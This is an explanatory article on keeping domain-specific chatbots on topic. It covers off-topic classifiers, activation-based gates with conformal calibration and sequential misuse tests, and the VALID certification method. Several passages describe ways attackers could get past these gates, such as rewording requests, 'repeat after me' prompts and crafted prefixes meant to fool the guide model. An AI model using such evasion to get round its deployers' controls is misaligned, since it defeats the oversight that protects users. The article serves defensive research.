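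The detectors did nearly as well on invented pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models as on GPT-4o's. Results were more mixed on requests from outside sources. Chua and colleagues took harmful requests from three existing collections and paired each with a random system prompt, which made nearly all of them off-topic. The cross-encoder caught 83%, 78% and 74% of the requests in the three collections, and the bi-encoder caught 99%, 97% and 86%. The cross-encoder had done better on GPT-4o's pairs, so results on invented data did not predict which design would work better on outside requests.

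On a fourth collection, JailbreakBench, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.72 for the cross-encoder and 0.83 for the bi-encoder. These scores may be unfairly low because the collection also contains benign requests. A benign request paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too, so the detectors may have been penalized for correctly rejecting it.

Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English and with single messages. They note that the method suits chatbots with a well-defined job, since few messages are off-topic for a general-purpose chatbot. Their agency's services usually refuse a message when its estimated probability of being off-topic reaches a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

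### Newer classifiers

Whether a message is on-topic can depend on the earlier conversation. For example, "And how much would that be?" could be about a dose or about tax. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-Topic-Control* therefore reads the system prompt and the whole conversation before labelling the last message on-topic or off-topic. It is a version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the CantTalkAboutThis conversations, and it is much bigger than the detectors from Singapore. The model card gives no scores, and NVIDIA recommends thorough testing in fields that the training data don't cover.

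In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), adding the same conversations to a general safety classifier's training data also raised its score on a benchmark of deployers' own rules from 0.862 to 0.909, but the gain on a second benchmark was only 0.002.

A large general model can also act as the classifier. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* check, for example, has a model such as GPT-5 compare each request with a description of the business, and blocks the request if the model's confidence that it is off-topic reaches a threshold the deployer sets. This needs no training, but it requires a call to a large model for every request, which removes much of the saving.

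In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of that call. Their classifiers had to sort requests into law, finance and health and reject everything else. The trained classifiers had learnt only from requests in those three fields. The models used as judges are now old, so the gap in speed is more informative than the exact error rates.

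| Classifier | In-domain sorted correctly | Out-of-domain rejected | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 95.7% | 88.0% | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as a judge | 95.7% | 87.9% | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 4 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 4 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 0.1 ms |
| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% | 9 ms |

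WideMLP is a very simple network that classifies a request by the words it contains, ignoring their order. It estimates the probability that the request belongs to each of the three fields and rejects it if every estimate is below the threshold, so here a higher threshold means more refusals. With a threshold of 0.99, it rejected slightly more out-of-domain requests than the large models in a small fraction of the time, but it also failed on about one in six in-domain requests.

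ModernBERT is a more sophisticated language model, yet it accepted four out of five out-of-domain requests. It distinguished law, finance and health requests almost perfectly, but was apparently just as confident when a request belonged to none of these domains. High accuracy inside the domain is therefore no evidence that a classifier will recognise requests outside it.

Five of the seven out-of-domain collections in this test consist of toxic or offensive text, which is easier to notice than a polite off-topic question. One of the other two contains 128 ordinary questions about machine learning. GPT-4o Mini rejected 45% of them and Llama rejected 46%, while WideMLP rejected 94% at its stricter threshold.

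Published results on genuine requests are rarer and less encouraging. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes an off-topic classifier for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management service. The researchers had 250 real on-topic queries and used a language model to generate 250 off-topic ones. A second model tried to distinguish the generated queries from the real ones and explained its choices, and a third used those explanations to improve the instructions for the next batch. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on the 500 queries.

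Lakara and colleagues tested their classifier on 200 real queries, of which people had labelled 154 as proper and 46 as off-topic. The classifier got 76% right. A program that accepted everything would have got 77% right, so they emphasise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for proper and off-topic queries. Their classifier's macro F1 was 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2 as a judge. The classifier's accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 proper ones. GPT-5.2 caught about two off-topic queries. Another language model had written GPT-5.2's instructions, so a careful description of the service might have helped it considerably.

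All the off-topic queries in training were invented and all the proper ones were real, so the classifier may have learnt partly to recognise machine-written text, which would not help with real customers' queries. The procedure for making the invented queries realistic did reduce this problem, since a classifier trained on queries from a single round of invention scored only 0.45. The result is still far below the 99% that Chua and colleagues measured on invented messages, and a health service should expect results closer to JPMorgan's until it has tested on real patients' requests.

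### Reading the decision from a hidden layer

None of these classifiers comes with a guarantee, and deployers generally choose the thresholds by judgement or trial. For example, the railway assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) refuses a query if its average similarity to the retrieved documents is below 0.3. Its designers chose that threshold as strict enough to stop most unwanted behaviour, but they cannot tell from the threshold alone how many engineers with legitimate questions the assistant will turn away.

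Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, replace this choice with a calculation. Their classifier, which they call a gate, uses the activations of the generalist model itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Write z_ℓ(x) for the activations in layer ℓ at the last token of the request x. The gate's score is

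S(x) = σ(w · z_ℓ(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The formula multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the request looks more out-of-domain. The researchers find the weights w by fitting the formula to examples of in-domain and out-of-domain requests, without changing the language model. The probe that Yunis and colleagues tested works similarly.

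Li and colleagues next choose which of the model's layers to use. They fit a separate set of weights for every layer, compare the layers' AUROC on further examples, keep the best layer, and make no further changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-domain request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-domain one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most earlier methods use the model's final layer or its output probabilities, where information about the subject of a request may already be mixed with the choice of the next word.

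The model has to read the request to produce these activations, so the gate saves only the computation needed to write an answer. It increased reading time only slightly, from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. The deployer also needs access to the activations, which suppliers of closed models do not normally provide.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

SCOPE gets this guarantee by setting the threshold with conformal calibration. The deployer first chooses ε, the share of in-domain requests it is willing to refuse, and collects M in-domain requests that were not used to fit the gate or choose the layer.

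Suppose the health service picks ε = 0.05 and has M = 999 such requests. It computes their scores, sorts them from lowest to highest, and takes the 950th as the threshold τ. (The position is (M + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up if necessary.) The gate refuses any request that scores above τ.

When a new patient writes in, the service has 1,000 scores, counting the new one. If the new request is the same kind as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the order from first to thousandth. The gate refuses the request only if its score ranks 951st or later, which covers 50 of the 1,000 places, so the probability of a wrongful refusal is 5%.

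Li and colleagues state the limit for any in-domain request x as

P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1),

which is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 in this example. The extra term leaves room for a slightly simpler rule that ranks only the M calibration scores, without counting the new one. With 99 calibration requests instead of 999, the limit would be 0.06.

This argument requires only that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which follows from an assumption called exchangeability. It doesn't matter how the language model works, how well the weights fit or how the scores are spread. Requests are exchangeable if their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the new request in with the 999 older ones, nobody could do better than chance at picking it out from its score. Requests drawn at random from the same unchanging pool of patients are exchangeable.

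In many ordinary situations, the requests used for calibration are not exchangeable with later ones. If the service calibrates its gate on winter requests about coughs and flu, summer questions about hay fever and ticks may score differently. Invented requests are not exchangeable with real ones either. The method from Singapore can give a new service a working detector on its first day, but the service cannot calibrate a limit until it has collected genuine requests and someone has sorted out those that do not belong.

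### Testing a stream of requests

A single refusal is weak evidence of misuse, because the gate also refuses about one proper request in twenty. A run of refusals is stronger evidence, and may mean that people are using the service for something else, as developers did with Chipotle's chatbot. SCOPE includes a test for this that keeps a running total of the evidence.

The total starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by p₁/q, and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − q). The baseline q is the highest rate at which the gate should reject in-domain requests. The design rate p₁, which the deployer has to fix in advance, is the rejection rate the deployer would expect from misuse. With q = 0.051 and p₁ = 0.5, a rejection multiplies the total by about 9.8 and an acceptance by about 0.53. If the gate rejects the first two requests, the total reaches about 96. The table follows a less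 clear-cut sequence.

| Request | Decision | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Reject | 9.80 | 5.17 |
| 3 | Accept | 0.53 | 2.72 |
| 4 | Reject | 9.80 | 26.68 |

If the deployer has set the mark at 20, the fourth request triggers an alarm. The mark limits false alarms. When the gate rejects 5.1% of requests, the average multiplier is 0.051 × 9.80 + 0.949 × 0.53, which is 1, so the evidence does not rise on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever holds 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The health service can therefore check the evidence after every request, whereas an ordinary significance test repeated that often would eventually raise a false alarm.

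The design rate determines what the test can detect. With p₁ = 0.5, the evidence grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 22% of requests. If 5% of the health chatbot's traffic is out-of-domain and the gate catches nearly all of it, the gate rejects between 9% and 10% of all requests, including those it rejects by mistake, so the evidence shrinks towards zero. With p₁ = 0.1, the evidence from the same traffic would pass the mark after about 190 requests on average. Li and colleagues use a design rate of 0.3 and a stricter mark of 100 in their main experiments.

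### How well the gate worked

The most demanding comparison used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 kinds. The researchers treated 38 kinds as the domain and 39 as out-of-domain, so the gate had to separate requests that all concern banking. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The last column gives the share of in-domain requests each method would refuse with its threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-domain requests.

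| Score | AUROC | In-domain refused |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE's linear score | 0.958 | 18% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.671 | 83% |
| Model's confidence in its next word | 0.468 | 97% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a request's activations lie from the average in-domain request, adjusted for how much in-domain requests normally vary. It uses only in-domain examples, while the linear score also uses out-of-domain ones, so part of SCOPE's advantage comes from more information. Its false rejection rate of 18% is by far the lowest here but would still be unacceptable for a health service.

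In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues calibrated each gate to a 5% false rejection rate and counted how many requests it refused.

| Domain | Test requests | Linear score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | German–English translation data | 100% | 100% |
| Travel questions | Banking questions | 94% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 0% |
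| 38 kinds of banking question | 39 other kinds | 4% | 18% |
| 38 kinds of banking question | Paraphrases of in-domain questions | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

In the first four rows, a good gate should refuse nearly everything. With either score, the gate did so when the subjects were far apart, but with the linear score it refused only 4% of the other kinds of banking question. The linear score's AUROC on those questions was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing and far below the 0.958 in the first comparison. The most likely reason is that the gate in the first comparison was trained on the same kinds of out-of-domain question as those in the test, while the second comparison tested it on new kinds. Yunis and colleagues found a similar weakness in training a model to refuse.

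A language model reworded 500 banking questions without changing what the customer wanted, so the gate should have accepted at least 95% of them. It refused 13% when it used the linear score and all of them when it used Mahalanobis distance. The 5% limit did not apply because machine-written paraphrases are not exchangeable with the customers' original questions. A gate that measures distance from familiar requests may therefore reject people merely for writing in an unfamiliar style. The sequential test with the linear score also raised false alarms in 40% of the streams of paraphrases.

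The last row shows a calibration check on fresh requests from the same source. The refusal rates of 6% and 5% are about what the theory predicts. With the linear score, the sequential test raised a false alarm in about 2% of these streams. The nominal limit was 1%, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to mean much.

A different score can avoid the need for out-of-domain examples. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two specialised medical models, one for eye diseases and one for mental health. They switched off more and more of the most active units in a layer until the model's answer changed in meaning, on the theory that this takes more units when the question is within the model's speciality. They then calibrated the result with in-domain questions, much as SCOPE does. This detected questions from other branches of medicine better than the simpler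 versions they compared it with. But the model has to generate its answer again after each step, and GPT-4o has to compare the answers, so the method loses the low computing requirements that make a separate check attractive. For the mental health model, false alarms also exceeded the stated limit at some of the looser settings, which Gupta and colleagues attributed to unrepresentative calibration data.

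### What the limit covers, and for whom

The conformal limit caps how often the gate refuses in-domain requests, but not how many out-of-domain requests get through. A gate that refused 5% of messages at random would satisfy the limit, and it would have caught slightly more of the unfamiliar banking questions than the linear score did.

A deployer could try calibrating on a sample of out-of-domain requests instead. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to calibrate each class of examples separately. This would limit how many out-of-domain requests the gate accepts, but only for requests exchangeable with the sample. A service can collect in-domain requests, which form a fairly stable population, but nobody has a representative sample of everything else that people might type. Attackers also choose their requests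 because the gate accepts them.

Even for proper requests, the limit holds only on average over all the sets of 999 calibration requests that the health service might have collected. The service has only one set and uses the same threshold every day. If the requests in that set have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the gate will refuse too many patients for as long as that threshold is in use. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call such calibration sets "unlucky" and warn that they can make results systematically invalid for the people who rely on them.

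*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes a theorem that gives the size of this effect for independent requests. The false rejection rate of one fixed gate is distributed around ε with a variance of about ε(1 − ε)/(M + 2). For ε = 0.05 and M = 999, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. Most gates would refuse between 3.7% and 6.4% of proper requests, and about two in five would exceed the stated limit of 5.1%. With only 99 calibration requests, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. This may explain why one of the gates that Li and colleagues calibrated to 5% refused 8.6% of proper banking questions.

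The remedy is a more lenient threshold. If the health service uses the 961st score instead of the 950th, it can be 95% confident that its own gate refuses fewer than 5% of proper requests, but the gate will catch somewhat fewer out-of-domain requests. Bates and colleagues provide a more general version that covers every possible threshold at once.

The same problem affects the sequential test, which assumes that the fixed gate rejects in-domain requests at a rate no higher than the baseline. If the gate's true rate is 6.4%, the average multiplier in the earlier example is about 1.12 instead of the 1 of a fair game, so the proof that false alarms occur at most 1 time in 20 no longer applies. Bates and colleagues show that the problem can also raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, another standard way of combining evidence from many requests. With three times as many test requests as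 calibration requests, the rate rises from 5% to 20.5%. The stricter threshold also helps here. With a baseline of 5%, it limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, with 5% for unlucky calibration and 5% for the test itself.

A low overall false rejection rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a tenth of the health service's patients write in a second language. The gate could refuse half of their proper requests and none of anyone else's, and its overall false rejection rate would still be 5%. The service can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but only if it knows which group a patient belongs to and has enough examples from each. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which describes another gate built on a model's internal activations, lists uneven refusals among users or topics as a risk and recommends monitoring the pattern of errors over time.

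Such monitoring is necessary in any case, because the requests a service receives change. A new illness brings new questions, and patients refused by the gate try again with different wording. Li and colleagues tested their method on stored requests in shuffled order, and they acknowledge that real requests may change over time or in response to the gate. Once they do, the 5% limit may no longer hold.

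An attacker can get past the gate even if the population of requests stays the same. The gate always gives the same request the same score, so a wording of a tax question that gets through once will get through every time. The deployer can add that wording to the training examples and fit new weights, but the old threshold was set for the old scores, so the deployer then has to recalibrate the gate on in-domain requests that were not used for training.

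## Comparing each answer with a model that knows only the domain

Tests against known attacks cannot show how well a defence will work against new ones, and training a model to refuse does not remove what it has learnt. Emde and colleagues therefore argue for a limit on out-of-domain answers that holds for every possible prompt. They call setting such a limit "domain certification".

Researchers had already certified image classifiers against attack. Earlier certificates for language models covered only small changes to a given input, such as a few replaced tokens, so they are of little use to a health service whose users can type anything.

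In their method, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), the generalist model writes an answer, and a small guide model trained only on text from the domain computes how likely that answer is. Advice on rental income, for example, is likely under the generalist model but very unlikely under a guide model trained only on medical text. The system withholds the answer when the gap between the two likelihoods is too large.

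### Limits on one answer and on a forbidden set

An atomic certificate concerns a single answer. A model L has an atomic certificate with limit ε_y for the answer y if

L(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

"Every prompt" includes nonsense, disguised questions and strings an attacker found by automated search. An "answer" is one exact sequence of tokens, so the same tax advice with one word changed is a different answer with its own limit.

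The best known limit for an ordinary language model is 1, which rules nothing out. A user can type "Repeat after me" followed by almost any sentence, and the model will probably repeat it. The deployer has to add something to the model to get a useful limit. That limit should be loose for answers in the domain, so that patients can still receive them, and tight for answers in the forbidden set F.

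A domain certificate covers the whole forbidden set. In the published definition from Emde and colleagues, a model has a domain certificate with limit ε for F if

L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F.

The best domain certificate is therefore the loosest atomic limit in F. If F held only three answers, with limits of 10⁻²⁰, 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶, the best domain certificate would be 10⁻⁶. It limits the chance of each forbidden answer separately, not the combined chance of receiving any one of them.

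A health service cannot list every out-of-domain answer it wants to prevent, such as all possible tax advice, poems and computer programs. Emde and colleagues therefore compute the domain certificate on a finite sample of these answers and treat the result as an approximation for F. An atomic certificate covers a single answer, so the deployer can calculate its limit exactly.

### An ideal generator and its substitute

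Suppose someone had a perfect generator for the domain, written Ω. It would give high likelihood to good health answers and a likelihood of exactly zero to everything in F. The deployer could then require that, for every prompt x and every answer y,

L(y | x) ≤ 2^k × Ω(y),

where k is a number that the deployer chooses. If Ω gives an answer a high likelihood, the requirement leaves L free to do the same. If Ω gives an answer zero, L must also give it zero, because 2^k times zero is zero.

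In information theory terms, this requirement means that the Rényi divergence of order infinity between L and Ω is at most k. That divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio L(y | x)/Ω(y) over all answers y, so the limit applies to every answer. Many other measures of the difference between two models average over answers, and the average can be small even when one piece of tax fraud advice has a very high ratio.

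No one has Ω, so Emde and colleagues replace it with a guide model, G. They train G from scratch because a ready-made language model has usually been trained on much of the web, including plenty of tax advice, and would assign such advice a fairly high likelihood. A model trained only on medical text gives low probabilities to the tokens of a tax answer, so the likelihood of the whole answer falls exponentially with its length. In the medical experiment described below, the gap between the guide's likelihoods for in-domain and out-of-domain answers grew as the answers got longer. But a language model gives some probability to every token, so G(y) never reaches zero and the resulting limits are small but not zero.

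The guide would answer patients poorly on its own, although it would hardly ever give them tax advice. Emde and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off on an artificial task, sorting a string of numbers. A small model trained only on sorting produced correct sequences 60% to 67% of the time, depending on how much of the sequence it received at the start. A larger model trained on sorting and several other tasks was correct 91% to 93% of the time. The larger model had also seen more data, so the result does not isolate the effect of specialisation, but a deployer's guide and general model would differ in the same ways. VALID uses the guide only to score text, which is much easier than answering patients.

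The guide also does not take the prompt as input. It computes G(y), the likelihood of the answer alone, whereas the generalist model computes L(y | x). If the guide were given the prompt too, an instruction to repeat some tax advice could raise both likelihoods together, and the gap between them would disappear. Without the prompt, G(y) is fixed for each answer once training ends, whatever the user types. The disadvantage is that the guide cannot identify which question a reply such as "Once a year" answers.

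An attacker can still try to influence the guide through the answer. Emde and colleagues consider a user who tells the generalist model to begin its reply with a string of odd characters, chosen to raise the probabilities the guide gives to the text that follows. They think this would be difficult because the attacker learns only whether the system accepted an answer, not the guide's likelihoods. The string would also have to make the guide give high probability to a whole passage on a subject it wasn't trained on.

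### The algorithm

The deployer chooses two numbers in advance: the threshold k and the maximum number of tries T. For each prompt x, the software then does the following:

1. It has the generalist model L write an answer y.
2. It counts the tokens in y and calls the number N.
3. It computes both likelihoods and the logarithm of their ratio, log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)).
4. If this logarithm is at most k × N, it sends y to the user and stops.
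5. Otherwise it discards y and goes back to step 1, unless it has already made T tries.
6. After T failed tries, it returns a fixed message, "Abstained".

The health service could replace "Abstained" with a polite sentence about what the chatbot is for. Emde and colleagues adapted this procedure, a form of rejection sampling, from a method for preventing models from reproducing copyrighted text.

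The logarithm has base 2, so k is measured in bits per token, and each additional bit doubles the allowed ratio between the two models' probabilities. With k = 2, an answer passes if the generalist model's probability per token is on average at most four times the guide's. This average is a geometric mean because token probabilities multiply.

The generalist model and the algorithm together form a system, M. Its likelihood M(y | x) is the probability that a user who types x receives y.

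### Why the limit holds for every prompt

The theorem says that for every prompt x and every answer y of N tokens,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

For any given prompt x and answer y, the numbers L(y | x), G(y) and N are fixed, so y either always passes the test with that prompt or always fails it.

If y fails, the system never returns it. M(y | x) is then zero, which is below any limit.

If y passes, then log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN. Undoing the logarithm turns this into L(y | x)/G(y) ≤ 2^(kN), and multiplying both sides by G(y) gives

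L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

The left side is the probability that the generalist model writes y on any one try.

For example, to return y on the third try, the system must reject the first two answers and the generalist model must then write y. The probability of rejecting the first two is at most 1, so the probability of returning y on the third try is at most L(y | x), and therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The same limit holds for every other try. Because the system returns at most one answer, the probability that it returns y is the sum of the probabilities for the separate tries. There are at most T tries, so this sum is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y), which is the limit in the theorem.

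The same limit holds for every prompt x, so no prompt can push the probability of y above it. The system therefore has an atomic certificate of 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for each answer y, and its domain certificate is the largest of these values over F.

The theorem holds even if both models are poor, but a badly trained guide can make the limits too loose to be useful or cause the system to refuse many patients.

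The proof requires that L(y | x) be the probability with which the software draws y. Many services adjust a model's probabilities before drawing a token, for instance by keeping only the few most likely tokens. The deployer then has to compute the likelihood with the same adjustments, or the limit no longer applies. Emde and colleagues avoided this problem in their three main experiments by sampling from the unadjusted probabilities. The deployer also needs a generalist model that gives access to its token probabilities.

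### What an attacker has to do

An attack normally tries to make the unwanted answer as likely as possible. This backfires against VALID, as Emde and colleagues show with the sentence "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. Suppose the system makes one try, and the guide's likelihood and the threshold set a limit of 0.1% for this sentence. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | L writes the sentence | Test | User receives it |
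|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to repeat the sentence | 90% | Fails | 0% |
| "What does a cow drink?" | 2% | Fails | 0% |
| "Which animal drinks milk?" | 0.05% | Passes | 0.05% |

The sentence passes only with the prompt that makes the generalist model unlikely to write it. An attacker whose prompt fails must look for another that makes the sentence less likely. With the best possible prompt, its probability is exactly 0.1%, the highest the limit allows.

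Finding that prompt is harder than an ordinary attack because the attacker has to maximise L(y | x) while keeping it below 2^(kN) × G(y). That bound depends on a guide model, which the deployer probably keeps private. Emde and colleagues suggest that this makes VALID harder to attack in practice, though they did not run such attacks. The theorem's limit holds even against an attacker who knows everything about both models.

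### A worked example

Emde and colleagues use example probabilities to illustrate the difference between a health answer about a child's fever and a tax answer about rental income, each ten tokens long. The generalist model gives every token in both answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the health answer and 0.01 in the tax answer. The threshold is k = 2 bits, with one try allowed (T = 1).

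For ten tokens, 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million. Multiplying the guide's likelihood by this number gives the limit.

| | Health answer | Tax answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under L | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Likelihood under G | 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³ | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| Limit, 2²⁰ × G | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Decision at k = 2 | Accept | Reject |

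The generalist model assigns both answers a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰, so its likelihood alone could not separate them. The health answer passes because this value is below its limit of 10⁻⁷, while the tax answer fails because the value is ten thousand times its limit of 10⁻¹⁴.

With the prompt in this example, the user cannot receive the tax answer. With a different prompt the answer might pass, but only if the generalist model's average probability per token dropped from 0.1 to 0.04 or less. The user would then receive the answer at most once in about 10¹⁴ requests.

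### Why the threshold grows with length

The algorithm compares the log ratio with k × N because the log ratio grows with the answer's length. In the example, each additional token adds 1 bit to the health answer's log ratio and 3.3 bits to the tax answer's.

A single threshold for answers of all lengths would wrongly refuse some long answers and wrongly accept some short ones. Suppose the health service set it at 20 bits, which works for ten tokens. A health answer of 30 tokens has a log ratio of 30 bits, so the system would refuse it. A tax answer of five tokens has a log ratio of about 17 bits, so the system would accept it. Dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens fixes this, because the health answer then scores 1 bit per token and the tax answer 3.3, whatever their length. Real answers are less regular, but in the medical experiment Emde and colleagues also found that the log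 ratios rose with length and that a threshold per token separated the two kinds of answer much better.

The certificate's limit still depends on the answer's length, and it is loosest for short forbidden answers. Each additional token multiplies the limit by 2^k times the guide's probability for that token. For the tax answer this factor is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04, so the limit is about 10⁻⁷ for five tokens, 10⁻¹⁴ for ten and 10⁻²⁸ for twenty.

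The factor can also exceed 1. With k = 7, for example, it would be 128 × 0.01 = 1.28, and the limit for the tax answer would rise with every token. A limit above 1 is uninformative because no probability can be higher than 1. Apart from the small effect of the number of tries, a certificate is informative only if the guide's average probability per token is below 1/2^k.

### The link to likelihood-ratio tests

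Comparing two likelihoods is a standard statistical method for deciding which of two known sources produced an observation. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given rate of wrongly rejecting observations from one source, no other test catches more observations from the other.

Refusing every text that gets a low likelihood from a model trained on the domain can fail badly, because likelihood also depends on a text's length and predictability, whatever its subject. Dividing that likelihood by a second model's likelihood cancels much of this effect, because short or repetitive texts get a high likelihood from both models.

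Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, measured the difference. They further trained a copy of a general model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. When they tried to separate such posts from sentences in film reviews, the general model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, where guessing would score 0.5. It ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, probably because the review sentences are short. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods had an AUROC of 1.000. With full-length film reviews, likelihood alone scored 0.755 and the ratio again scored 1.000. These subjects are easy to tell apart, and at least one earlier method, which measures distances between a model's internal representations, also reached 1.000 on the review sentences.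 The experiment is therefore better evidence against using likelihood alone than for preferring the ratio to every other method.

VALID only roughly meets the conditions of the 1933 result, because its two models imitate their sources imperfectly and only one takes the prompt as input. The result explains why the ratio is a sensible score, but it does not prove that VALID makes the fewest possible mistakes. The certificate depends on the separate proof given above.

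In an ordinary test, the threshold only sets the balance between wrongly refusing and wrongly accepting, but in VALID the threshold, k, also appears in the certified limit. Lowering k by one bit divides the limit for a 100-token answer by 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), but also makes the system refuse more patients. The threshold that best separates the two kinds of answer may therefore give a weaker certificate than the deployer wants.

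### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains. They trained all the guide models from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Domain | Generalist model | Guide's parameters | Out-of-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, sentence pairs from a reasoning test, an old Bible |
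| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General knowledge questions from SQuAD |

In the Shakespeare and news experiments, the researchers first took Gemma, an open model from Google, and trained it further on the domain. They cut each text into passages of 256 tokens and used one half as the prompt and the other as the answer. They included the Bible because its language is close to Shakespeare's.

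The medical experiment is the closest to the health chatbot. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, a collection of about 200,000 questions and answers based on medical research, and then on Llama's own answers to some of the same questions. A typical PubMedQA answer is that a certain kind of gangrene remains a surgical emergency despite extensive treatment. SQuAD, by contrast, contains questions on general subjects such as geography.

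These tests could have been too easy, because a guide might recognise Shakespeare by the names in capital letters, or newsgroup posts by their messy formatting, rather than by their content. The researchers therefore took the names out of capitals and had a language model tidy the posts.

The medical experiment excluded some of the hardest cases. It left out SQuAD's categories on medicine and related subjects, such as nutrition and the immune system, as well as ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could describe either a city's visitors or the spread of a disease. It also focused on answers of at least ten tokens. The results therefore show how well VALID separates medicine from clearly different subjects, but they don't show how it would treat a borderline question, such as one about sick pay.

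### Results on existing answers

Emde and colleagues first applied the test to answers already in the collections. For each answer, they computed how likely the generalist model was to write it and what limit VALID gave it.

The medical threshold that separated the answers best was k = 5.35, which rejected 99% of the out-of-domain answers and 1% of the proper ones. The difference between these two rates, called Youden's J, was largest at this threshold. If k is in bits, as in the theorem, the threshold allows the generalist model's probability per token to be up to about 41 times the guide's. Such a large allowance suggests that the guide assigns even good medical answers a much lower probability than Llama does.

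The researchers also set a stricter threshold in each experiment, at which the system refused 10% of proper answers. In all three domains, at least 95% of the out-of-domain answers then had a certified limit below 10⁻¹⁰. No prompt can make the system return any particular one of those answers more often than once in ten billion requests.

This number is less impressive than it sounds, because any particular long answer is improbable even without a restriction. Emde and colleagues therefore also report the constriction ratio, which compares the limit for the generalist model alone with the limit for the restricted system:

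constriction ratio = ε_y(L) / ε_y(M).

A ratio of 1,000 means VALID makes the limit on an answer's likelihood a thousand times tighter. The only proven limit for the generalist model alone is 1, and using it would overstate the improvement. The comparison instead uses L(y | x), the likelihood of the answer after its ordinary prompt. An attacker could probably find a prompt that makes the answer more likely, so this choice understates the improvement.

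For the tax answer in the worked example, the ratio is 10⁻¹⁰ divided by about 10⁻¹⁴, or roughly 10⁴. For the health answer, it is 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻³, so the limit is a thousand times higher than the answer's ordinary likelihood and does not restrict it. When the system makes only one try, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the answer fails the test with its ordinary prompt.

The table gives the median constriction ratio of the out-of-domain medical answers at the two thresholds.

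| Threshold chosen for | Proper answers refused | Median constriction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best separation | 1% | 10¹⁹ |
| A tighter certificate | 10% | 10²⁴ |

Refusing ten times as many proper answers made the typical limit about 100,000 times tighter. At the stricter threshold, 99% of the out-of-domain answers had a ratio above 10⁶. The medians for Shakespeare and computer science news were even higher. In those two domains, the ratio was highest for the out-of-domain texts that the generalist model was most likely to write, which a deployer most needs to restrict.

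Judged by their absolute limits, the medical certificates separated the two kinds of answer less well than the other certificates did. SQuAD's answers are much shorter than PubMedQA's, and short answers have looser limits. The separation improved greatly when the researchers resampled the answers so that both groups had the same spread of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens. The difference in length explains the weak result, but a real service would have the same problem whenever a forbidden answer is short.

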